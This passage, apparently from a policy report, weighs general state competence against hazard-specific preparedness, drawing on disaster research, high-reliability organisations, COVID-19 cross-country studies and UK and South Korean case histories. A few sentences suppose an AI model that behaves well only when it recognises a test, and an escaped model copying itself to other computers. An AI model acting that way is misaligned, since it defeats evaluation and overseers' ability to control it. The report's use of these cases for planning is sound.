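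These findings come from disasters that left most of the surrounding society intact. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Quarantelli argued that catastrophes are different in kind and used Hurricane Katrina as an almost textbook case. In a catastrophe, local officials may be unable to do their jobs, and neighbouring towns can't send help because they need it themselves. Software that disabled power grids across a continent would cause such a catastrophe, and general disaster plans would be much less reliable.

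### Whether preparing for one hazard helps with another

Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, tested whether hospitals ready for one kind of emergency are also ready for others. Assessors visited 24 Israeli hospitals and scored their preparation for mass-casualty events, mass poisonings and biological events such as pandemics. They used a list of 490 items, 239 of which applied to all three emergencies and the rest to only one.

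Hospitals that scored well on readiness for one type of emergency (mass casualties, biological events or poisonings) tended to score well on the others. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, so a hospital's rank on one type accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the variation in rank on another. Drills seemed to carry over best between types. Scores for mass-casualty training and drills had a correlation of 0.57 with overall readiness for biological events, and scores for biological drills had a correlation of 0.52 with readiness for mass casualties. Equipment mostly did not carry over. Scores for poisoning equipment had a correlation of 0.75 with readiness for poisonings but no significant correlation with readiness for the other two types.

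This is weaker support for all-hazards planning than the paper's title suggests. Israel's health ministry had told all hospitals to use similar principles for every emergency, so the study had no hospitals with separate plans to compare them with. If the 239 common items counted towards all three scores, that overlap alone would have produced some correlation. The assessors also scored preparation, which may not predict how many patients a hospital saves, a problem that also affects countries' pandemic preparedness scores.

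Adini and colleagues mention another possibility, that strong leadership made some hospitals better at preparing for every kind of emergency. This would weaken the case for all-hazards plans but support efforts to improve institutions in general.

### Objections from chemical, biological and nuclear planning

In the late 1990s the United States was training its cities to respond to terrorism, and public health experts complained that the training was designed for the wrong kind of emergency. Henderson (1999), in *The Looming Threat of Bioterrorism*, objected to the assumption that chemical and biological attacks were so similar that one expert, usually a chemist, could handle both. After a chemical attack, people near the release fall ill within minutes or hours, and firefighters and police can cordon off the site and decontaminate the victims. A release of smallpox or anthrax might go unnoticed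 for days or weeks, until patients turned up at doctors' offices and emergency rooms across the city with a disease that few of the doctors there had ever seen. There would be no useful site to cordon off, and most patients would not need decontaminating.

The first people to respond would therefore be doctors, nurses and laboratory staff, but planners had hardly involved them. O'Toole (1999) told Congress in *Terrorism Preparedness* that hospitals were almost entirely absent from planning for biological attacks and that few cities had practised for one. The government's volunteer disaster medical teams usually had about 30 members, only one or two of them physicians. American officials had money, training programmes and experience of coordinating large responses, but they could not know whom to coordinate without knowing how an epidemic starts.

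Quarantelli answered part of this. He agreed that disasters differ in important ways, such as how fast they begin and how much warning they give, but thought these differences cut across the usual categories. Most earthquakes and explosions, for example, arrive without warning. He also allowed for special provisions within a general plan, such as how to decontaminate an area after a radiation leak. But a biological attack that nobody notices for two weeks changes who detects it, who responds first and what they do, so a city would have to rewrite much of its plan rather than add a few pages.

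Henderson wanted to strengthen public health and infectious disease services, which would also help with natural epidemics. A good network of disease laboratories does little for earthquake victims, but it can help against hundreds of diseases, including some that nobody has seen before. So some useful competence is broader than preparing for one named threat but narrower than running a government well. The equivalent for AI might be staff who know how to test models and trace what is running on large computers, since they would be useful against several different dangers.

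Planning for radiation shows how a health service can combine general and specific preparation with little extra effort. Israeli hospitals base their plans for radiation casualties on their plans for poisonings, and only seven referral hospitals need a special procedure. *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* similarly concludes that many elements of preparedness are common to all hazards, but chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents also need specific measures.

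In March 2025 a White House executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, directed officials to review preparedness policies and "move away from an all-hazards approach". It also called for a national register that quantifies risks to infrastructure. Marble, a practising emergency manager, replied in *It's Not Broken, Just Misunderstood* that all-hazards planning never excluded plans for specific threats.

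A register like this is most useful for hazards with a long record, such as floods. For an AI catastrophe, the estimates of worried and sceptical forecasters have differed by a factor of more than 100. The number in the register, and any spending based on it, would depend mainly on which forecasters officials asked.

### Why capable countries lose fewer people

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, used annual deaths from natural disasters in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002 to test how income, geography and institutions affect the toll. Richer nations had no fewer disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died in them, so something about how they prepared or responded must have saved lives. Democracies and nations with better institutions also lost fewer people.

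Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa 2012) summarizes research that linked fewer casualties to higher income, lower inequality, less corruption and more democracy. These factors tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A rich country, for example, can afford stronger buildings even if its officials are mediocre. Still, this is fairly good evidence that capable states do better against familiar hazards.

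Comparisons of disaster death tolls are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar hazards than about familiar ones. A well-run government in an earthquake zone has had decades to write building codes, train inspectors and prosecute builders who cheat. By the time the next earthquake comes, it has turned much of its general competence into specific capacity to deal with earthquakes. The death tolls reflect both the general competence and this specific capacity, and a government facing an unprecedented danger would have had no chance to develop the second.

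A generally competent country can still suffer many deaths from a natural hazard that is unusual there. France had good hospitals and a well-funded government in August 2003, when an exceptional heatwave killed about 15,000 people. Its general competence did not prevent the deaths, but it helped the country learn from them, and the government introduced a national heatwave plan the following year.

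### Resilience and its limit

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies should rely mainly on this kind of learning. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted two ways of managing risk, which *Carrying the Fire* quotes him as calling "trial and error, and trial without error". Trial without error requires anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Trial and error requires resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms, but argued that resilience is usually the better strategy.

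Wildavsky's argument is strongest when nobody knows which danger is coming, because most of the money spent on prevention goes to dangers that never arrive. Money, knowledge and flexible organisations can help with whatever does arrive, so he saw wealth as a form of safety. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, summarises this part of his argument as "wealthier is healthier", and Kahn's results on natural disasters fit it well.

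Whether prevention or resilience reduces damage more depends on how well people can predict the danger. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one of 20 equally likely dangers is coming. A government can afford either to prevent five of them or to build resilience by funding services that would halve the damage from any of them. Prevention would reduce the expected damage by 25 percent, and resilience would reduce it by 50 percent. But if experts can narrow the list to six, preventing five of those would reduce the expected damage by 83 percent.

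The comparison also changes if people cannot recover from the damage. Services that help them rebuild are then useless, while preventing five of the 20 dangers still removes a quarter of the risk. Wildavsky had recognised this limit ten years before the book. He and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, we would need to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover.

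People also have to notice an error and correct it before it happens again on a larger scale. They will be able to do this with many AI failures. If a company's customer-service system gives out wrong refunds, for example, the company loses some money and fixes the system. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developers may not discover the error until the model has done serious harm.

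A government choosing between anticipation and resilience has to judge which errors it could survive. It can use past floods to judge this for a flood, but for a new technology it needs some technical understanding of how failures might spread, so even relying on general resilience requires some hazard-specific knowledge.

### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents, even though a disaster would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes research inside three of them: the US air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid, including the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted. Researchers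 call them high-reliability organisations.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the cooling water the reactor needed.

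Perrow thought no form of management could handle a system that was both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict obedience to rules. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers replied that the crews did both. They followed the normal chain of command in quiet periods, but when many planes were landing, experienced people of low rank made decisions that their superiors would usually make.

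The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have been difficult for Perrow's theory, because the US military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation. But Sagan found evidence in formerly secret archives of what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls "a hidden history of frightening 'close calls'".

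In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The planes were already moving when someone drove out and signalled the pilots to stop.

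Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that near misses like those Sagan describes can count as evidence for either Perrow's theory or high reliability theory. In this case, Perrow's supporters can point out that two unrelated problems combined in a way nobody had planned for, and that a safety device caused the danger, while supporters of high reliability theory can say that somebody caught the mistake in time.

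The lack of accidental nuclear detonations doesn't show that the organisations involved were safe either, since an organisation can go decades without a rare catastrophe and still be dangerous. Sagan's evidence refutes the idea that disciplined organisations can count on avoiding serious errors, but it doesn't show that good management made no difference. Secrecy probably increased the danger, since people who worked with the weapons could not learn from close calls they never heard about.

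The research on high reliability has its own weaknesses. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* describes how the project encouraged researchers to watch risky organisations during normal operations, which gave them a detailed picture of how good organisations work. But they had chosen organisations that were already very reliable, and with no unreliable ones for comparison, it is hard to say which habits made the difference. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

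The organisations also had two advantages that people managing an unprecedented technology would lack. Their staff knew nearly everything technical about the systems they ran, and they practised constantly. An air traffic controller guides planes every working day, and a carrier's crew trains for months before it deploys. A company that releases a new AI model every few months has little time to practise with each one, and its developers can't fully explain how the models work.

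Some of the habits could still carry over. An AI company could reward people for reporting their own mistakes, study its close calls and let junior staff halt a dangerous operation, all without knowing much about the particular hazard. But a junior engineer with the authority to halt work on an AI model might not recognize a warning sign, whereas a sailor on a flight deck can stop a bad landing in time because she has watched hundreds of normal ones.

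## What cross-country data from COVID-19 show

In 2020 nearly every government faced the same new virus within a few months, and researchers had already scored how capable and well prepared most of them were. This makes COVID-19 the best, though imperfect, natural test so far of whether competence carries over to a new danger.

### Scores published before the pandemic

The first Global Health Security Index came out on 24 October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The center's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) described the index as the first comprehensive assessment of health security across 195 countries.

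For the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *GHS Index* (2019), researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country. Five of the six categories mostly concern infectious disease: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients and keeping international commitments. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions, including the political system and how effective the government is. The index therefore measures both hazard-specific capacity and something close to general competence for each country. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and high-income countries averaged only 51.9.

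The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own voluntary assessment, the *Joint External Evaluation (JEE)*, which measures a country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to health threats so that the country can find its most serious gaps. About 100 countries had completed one by 2021. The scores seemed informative before the pandemic. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies had found fewer deaths from communicable diseases in countries with higher scores.

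The early results from COVID-19 reflected badly on the preparedness index. The United States and the United Kingdom had the two highest scores, but both did very badly. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of +0.35 between countries' index scores and their COVID-19 death rates as of 19 October 2020, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates.

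Well-prepared countries have better death records and older populations, which could produce this result even if preparation saved lives. Countries that record more of their COVID-19 deaths look worse than countries that miss most of theirs, and the virus was far more dangerous to old people. Later researchers tried to correct for both differences.

### The link with trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the Lancet, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, looking separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. It first estimated what each country's figures would have been if the country had been average on factors that governments mostly cannot change quickly. These factors included season, altitude and income for infections, and age, income and body weight for deaths among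 the infected. Age alone accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the death rate among infected people.

They then compared the adjusted figures with each of 28 indicators separately. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, 28 unrelated indicators would produce between one and two false positives on average, so the researchers divided the threshold by 28.

The Global Health Security Index, the WHO evaluation and their components had no meaningful association with infections or with deaths among the infected. The study's measure of government effectiveness, which reflects the perceived quality of public services, had no significant association with either outcome. State fragility, which measures how poorly a state provides basic services and copes with shocks, also had none. Taken alone, these results are evidence against the value of both specific preparation and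 general competence.

Three other indicators were associated with fewer infections: trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption. If the associations were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government, which is at about the 75th percentile, would have reduced infections worldwide by an estimated 12.9 percent. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3 percent. The uncertainty ranges were wide, at 6 to 18 percent and 24 to 51 percent respectively.

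Trust plausibly helps in a pandemic because people who trust a government are more likely to follow its advice, and people who trust their neighbours may expect them to follow it too. Where vaccines were widely available, countries with more trust and less corruption vaccinated more of their people. People in countries with less corruption also reduced their movements more.

But the 40.3 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that trust itself prevented infections. Bollyky and colleagues note that low trust in other people is closely correlated with inequality and corruption. People who live in crowded homes and can't afford to miss work may be more likely to catch a virus and have less reason to trust anyone, even if their lack of trust does nothing to spread it. The trust surveys also ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled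 the pandemic, and its success against the virus could have raised their trust.

Trust in government comes partly from competence, since officials can earn it by giving people accurate information, while trust in other people is mostly a property of the society. How much either would help with a different danger depends on who has to cooperate. Controlling a virus requires millions of people to change what they do every day, but shutting down an escaped AI model might require only a few dozen cloud companies to cooperate. In that case, the companies' trust in the government would matter more than citizens' trust in one another.

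Bollyky and colleagues conclude that a high score for preparedness or health care was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Several countries with excellent scores did badly, which is strong evidence that a high score was not sufficient. The evidence that it was not necessary is weaker, because their examples of low-scoring countries that did well include Burundi, where poor records make it hard to know how many people caught the virus or died of it.

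### General and specific components

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found a much more favourable result for 183 countries. They used excess mortality, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic, because it doesn't depend on whether a doctor tested the patient. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, and covered 2020 and 2021.

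To correct for age, they worked out how many people in each country would have died if those of every age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by this number:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the American death rate for age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. If a country had 5,000 excess deaths and would have had 10,000 at American rates, its ratio is 0.5.

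Before the age correction, index scores had a correlation of +0.11 with excess deaths per person, which could easily have been chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths than the ages of their populations would predict. Both figures used excess deaths, so the age correction alone reversed the sign. Switching from reported to excess deaths probably explains part of the earlier drop from +0.35 to +0.11, although the +0.35 figure also covers a shorter period.

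The results for separate components of the index are the most useful for the question of carry-over. For each component, the last column of the table gives the change in the mortality ratio associated with a score five points higher, among countries with the same income per person. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, widened because so many components were tested.

| Component | Correlation with mortality ratio | Change per five points, same income |
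|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| National health emergency plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
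| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |

Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation of any component tested. It accounted for about 36 percent of the variation between countries (0.60²), while a national emergency plan accounted for about 5 percent and an emergency response operation for almost none. This looks like good evidence that general competence helps. A government that makes and carries out policy well could write a plan for the new virus once it arrived, while a poorly administered one might be unable to follow the plan it already had.

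A country's score for dealing with antimicrobial resistance, which mostly concerns bacteria that survive antibiotics, also correlated with the mortality ratio, at −0.33. This was stronger than the correlation for having an emergency plan, although antibiotics do nothing against a virus. The most likely explanation is that wealth or good government helped, and that countries with good programmes on drug resistance also tend to be rich and well run. When Ledesma and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes, the association shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

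### How well the result holds up

These are simple correlations, and richer countries tend to score higher on nearly everything. They could buy vaccines sooner, and more of their citizens could work from home. The link with government effectiveness remains after adjusting for income, with the coefficient still at −0.21, but the interval for emergency plans then includes zero. However, Ledesma and colleagues tested each component separately, so they did not check whether a plan helped among countries with equally effective governments, or whether an effective government helped among countries with equally good plans.

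The specific components may also look weak because the index measures them badly. Researchers could check whether a government had published a plan, but not as easily whether officials had read it. Random errors in a measure weaken its correlations. If plans mattered as much as effective government, and the index measured government effectiveness perfectly, random errors would have to make up about 86 percent of the variation in plan scores to reduce a correlation of 0.60 to 0.23. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones could explain some of the gap.

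The choice of death estimates causes a more serious problem. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced the IHME estimates with those from WHO or The Economist, the association between the overall index and deaths disappeared. In countries with scores below 40, the IHME estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three organisations had to estimate their deaths with statistical models.

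Part of the association may come from how the IHME model estimated deaths. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports that the institute found weekly or monthly death counts for only 74 countries and territories, then used a statistical model to estimate deaths for all 191 in its analysis. The model's 15 inputs included an index of health-care access and quality and a measure of universal health coverage. If the model predicted fewer deaths in countries with better health care, and effective governments tend to provide better health care, then its estimates would link effective government to fewer deaths even in countries for which the institute had no weekly or monthly counts.

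But the risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness, was the only one that kept its association with lower mortality under all three sets of estimates. So the evidence for general competence, unlike the evidence for specific preparation, didn't depend on which estimates were used. Three of the eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index, so they had some reason to hope its other categories would do better.

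*National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* (da Silva, Novaes and colleagues, 2023) also found a link between governance and excess mortality, using The Economist's estimates. It combined measures of government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption into one score, because the four were too closely related to separate. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and over the longer periods to the end of 2021 and 2022. They also started vaccinating earlier. Despite the title, missing data reduced the main calculations to between 131 and 143 countries. The paper also dropped income before adding governance, because income did not help predict deaths at that stage. The governance score may therefore have picked up some of the benefits of being rich.

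*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, Journal of Global Health, July 2026) avoids most of the problem with modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries that had an index score and complete monthly death records for 2015 to 2024. It estimates expected deaths from the pre-pandemic trend. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, so the association is not just a product of the IHME model.

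But when Jang and colleagues split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the association weakened and was not significant within either group in most years. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, which is enough to produce a correlation across all 59 countries even if scores make no difference among countries at a similar stage of development. The researchers therefore read the index mainly as a marker of broader national capacity. Splitting a small sample makes real effects harder to detect, though, so the result doesn't show that preparation was useless.

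A single model for 2021 included all six categories and whether each economy was advanced or emerging. Only early detection and risk environment were significantly associated with lower mortality, and risk environment had the larger effect on the model's predictions. This is a better test than comparing one category at a time, and it again favours general competence, measured by risk environment, along with one specific ability, early detection. But advanced economies averaged 76 points for risk environment and emerging ones 60, with a typical spread of only about seven points within each group. Because the two groups' scores hardly overlap, it is difficult to separate the effects of good government from those of wealth.

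### Why the Lancet study found no effect of government effectiveness

Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME data but found no significant role for government effectiveness, possibly because they analyzed infections and deaths among the infected separately. If effective governments reduced each by 20 percent, total deaths would be 36 percent lower (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A study of total deaths might detect this larger effect even if separate analyses missed the two smaller ones.

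The order of the Lancet study's calculations may also have hidden some of the benefit of effective government. The study first removed the part of each country's results that income and other background factors could explain, then compared what was left with government effectiveness. Because rich countries tend to have effective governments, the first step would also have removed some of the benefit of good government. If income and government effectiveness have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the second step will find only 36 percent of the benefit (1 − 0.8²). Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by putting income and government effectiveness into the same calculation. The Lancet study's method would also have hidden some of the benefit of preparedness, because richer countries tend to be better prepared.

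The economist Ed Dolan reanalysed the Lancet data for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, in *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (Dolan, 2022). His own measure of state capacity combined indicators of how well governments administer policy, keep order and manage money. Like Bollyky and colleagues, he found no simple correlation between state capacity and infection rates across 152 countries. Instead, the data formed an arch, with infection rates rising with capacity among weaker states and then falling among states with above-average capacity. He found the same pattern using Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity.

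Dolan's explanation is that state capacity is associated with factors that have opposite effects on reported deaths. Strong states have better hospitals and public health services, which reduce deaths. They also have older populations, count deaths more accurately and control other infectious diseases better, which may leave people with less immunity to a new one. These three factors raise reported deaths, and they have the larger effect among weak states, while better health care has the larger effect among strong ones.

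He tested this on reported death rates with a model of the form

death rate = a + b × F + c × C + d × F × C

where F is the quality of health services and C combines age, accurate reporting and control of infectious disease. The model accounted for about 40 percent of the variation between countries. With C held fixed, better health services went with fewer deaths, although the simple correlation had pointed the other way. Adding trust in government and trust in other people raised the share to 51 percent, and both kinds of trust went with fewer deaths.

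The result shows how a real benefit of state capacity could disappear in a simple correlation, but it is only suggestive. Dolan warns that it is easy to find a curve that fits almost any data. He devised the model after seeing the arch, and including the accuracy of reporting in a model of reported deaths guarantees some of the fit. In the model, the factor that reduced deaths was the quality of health services, which strong states had spent decades building. As with building codes in earthquake zones, states had already used their general competence to develop a more specific capacity, and a government facing its first AI emergency may have nothing comparable.

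Dolan's analysis also suggests that trust and state capacity are compatible explanations. People who trust each other may find it easier to build good government, which in turn gives them reasons to trust. If so, a calculation that treats trust and state capacity as separate causes will attribute some of the effect of one to the other.

### Islands and closed borders

Island countries did unusually well. In the IHME analysis, the countries and territories with fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 were Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan. They could keep the virus out by closing their borders. Baum and colleagues give ten reasons why the index predicted national results so badly, one of which is that it did not consider geography.

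The index tracks excess mortality much more closely when islands are left out. Among non-island countries and territories, scores had a correlation of −0.53 with age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among 49 islands the correlation was only −0.17, which could easily be chance, and only the risk environment category was significantly linked to lower mortality. These figures need some caution because they use later IHME estimates, and the model behind those estimates, described in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, still draws on measures of health-care quality.

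Under "trade and travel restrictions", the index gave a country a higher score if it had not restricted travel because of recent outbreaks. This fitted the international health rules of the time, which discouraged such restrictions. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of +0.04 between this item and the mortality ratio, so following the rules on travel was not associated with fewer deaths.

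Specific knowledge from earlier epidemics therefore gave poor guidance on one of the most important decisions about COVID-19. Governments that closed their borders early needed the judgment to depart from the usual advice, as well as convenient geography. Geography would not help against every danger, since an AI model could copy itself to a computer on an island as easily as to one anywhere else.

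### Having capacity and using it

The United States had the highest index score in the world, but 62 countries had lower mortality ratios, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. The country ranked only 30th for risk environment among the 57 high-income countries in the study. Baum and colleagues point out that it scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept its public health agency from applying their knowledge.

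An index of capacity will predict deaths poorly if governments differ greatly in how much of their capacity they use. Suppose one country has a capacity of 80 and uses 40 percent of it, while another has a capacity of 40 and uses 80 percent. Both use 32 units and may lose the same share of their people. A researcher comparing the two would then find no link between capacity and death rates, even though either country would have done better with more capacity.

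The difference between having capacity and using it also affects the comparison of general and specific components. A rating of government effectiveness reflects how well a government carries out its policies, so it partly captures whether the government uses the capacity it has, which a published emergency plan does not show. This may be part of why government effectiveness predicted deaths better than the specific components did, rather than its being a general measure. A measure of how well each country's disease agencies performed in realistic exercises might have predicted deaths just as well. The 2019 index could not provide one because most countries had published little evidence that they had tested their capacities.

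Ledesma and colleagues added a measure of how strict each country's pandemic restrictions were, to account for governments' responses. The association between index scores and lower mortality became slightly stronger, as the change per five points went from −0.21 to −0.27. But strictness is a poor measure of whether a government used its capacity well, because a strict lockdown may come too late, and a government that traced the first cases quickly may not have needed one.

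Even a better measure of use would not explain why some governments used so little of what they had. Leaders may have ignored good advice, received bad advice or lacked the legal power to act on it. These failures call for different remedies, but they can all produce the same death rate, and researchers cannot use national scores to distinguish them.

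## Case histories of institutions facing something new

Investigators who read the minutes and question the people who were there can often find out why a government used its capacity badly. Britain's response to COVID-19 is the best-documented recent case, because a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett has had the legal power to demand documents and sworn evidence.

### The United Kingdom in 2020

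The virus was new, but related coronaviruses had caused SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, found that these had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even on the scale of a pandemic. She therefore disagreed with the witnesses and government departments who described the pandemic as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. But she accepted that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown virus that spread so widely.

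Britain seemed to have plenty of general competence. It had a professional civil service, a national health service, excellent scientists and regular emergency exercises. The Global Health Security Index ranked it first for responding quickly to an epidemic. Britain also had specific knowledge of pandemics, but most of its planning was for influenza.

The government's 2019 risk assessment included one scenario in which a flu pandemic killed 820,000 people and another in which a different new disease killed 200. Officials based the smaller outbreak on SARS and assumed that contact tracing would stop it. They had no scenario for a new disease other than flu that spread through the whole population.

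Their plans had the same gap, with little provision for stopping a large outbreak. Public Health England, the national health protection agency, could trace contacts and isolate patients, but it planned for a few hundred cases at most. The 2011 flu strategy covered a much larger outbreak but assumed that stopping the virus would be almost impossible. It aimed to help the country cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and included little on how to prevent them. The government virtually abandoned this strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

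Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that assuming the virus could not be stopped was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, but the evidence partly supports him. In 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, even though this was the danger Britain had studied most.

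Many witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink, while two rejected that explanation. The explanation is convenient for people who were in charge because it spreads the blame widely. Hallett points out that the word only describes an outcome, and that we still need to know how it came about.

Part of the answer is that officials decided what the experts would discuss. The virologist Wendy Barclay, who sat on a government committee on new respiratory viruses, said tasks from ministers and officials filled its agendas. She had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing the rest. This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group has only some of the important facts. Specialists in dangerous new diseases knew how to trace contacts, and flu planners knew how large a pandemic could become. Nobody combined this knowledge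 to ask how to trace contacts during a pandemic.

Poor preparation then led to slow decisions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025), ministers could not see how far the virus had spread because testing was limited, and the health department gave them misleading assurances. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, nearly half the total.

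That figure comes from 2021 modelling, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. It matches *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which estimates 48,600 deaths with the actual lockdown date and 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier. The range for the earlier lockdown is wide, from 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later than the actual date would have raised the toll to about 132,800.

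In a separate model, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acting one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74 percent and avoided an estimated 34,000 deaths. One week made such a difference because the epidemic was almost quadrupling every week. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by about 93 percent.

Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that the exact number is uncertain. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to an earlier order, and the researchers who built the 2021 model warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. But in both models, the delay caused many deaths.

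In the spring, the government lacked both information and urgency, so it is hard to say which did more harm. The autumn is a better test because by then scientists understood the virus much better, testing had expanded and advisers had warned of a second wave. The governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast still acted too late. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

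The failure in the autumn was therefore mostly a failure of general competence. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, gave ministers good advice, although Hallett (2025) points out in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that it was not designed for such a long crisis, in which it met 105 times in about two years. Ministers did not give it clear objectives, often bypassed the Cabinet and worked in what the inquiry called a "toxic and chaotic culture". Before 2020, Britain mainly lacked specific capacity, such as mass testing. Once it had more of that capacity, people still died because decisions were slow.

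### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. It was the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. South Korea was a rich country with a capable civil service, but its government responded slowly and at first refused to name the affected hospitals.

Afterwards the government changed the law so that health officials could use infected people's phone locations and card payments to trace where they had been, and regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. The country also added isolation rooms and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast.

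In late January 2020, when South Korea had only four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials met more than 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to make tests. Regulators approved the first test about a week later. South Korea, with 52 million people, reported about 900 COVID-19 deaths that year, while the United Kingdom, with 67 million, reported more than 70,000.

Comparing South Korea's response to MERS in 2015 with its response to Covid-19 in 2020 is more informative than comparing South Korea with Britain. The country's wealth and civil service changed little in those five years, while its laws, laboratories and hospital rooms for infectious disease changed a lot. This is good but not conclusive evidence that hazard-specific capacity helps, because the country had also elected a new president, and people who remembered MERS may have been quicker to take precautions.

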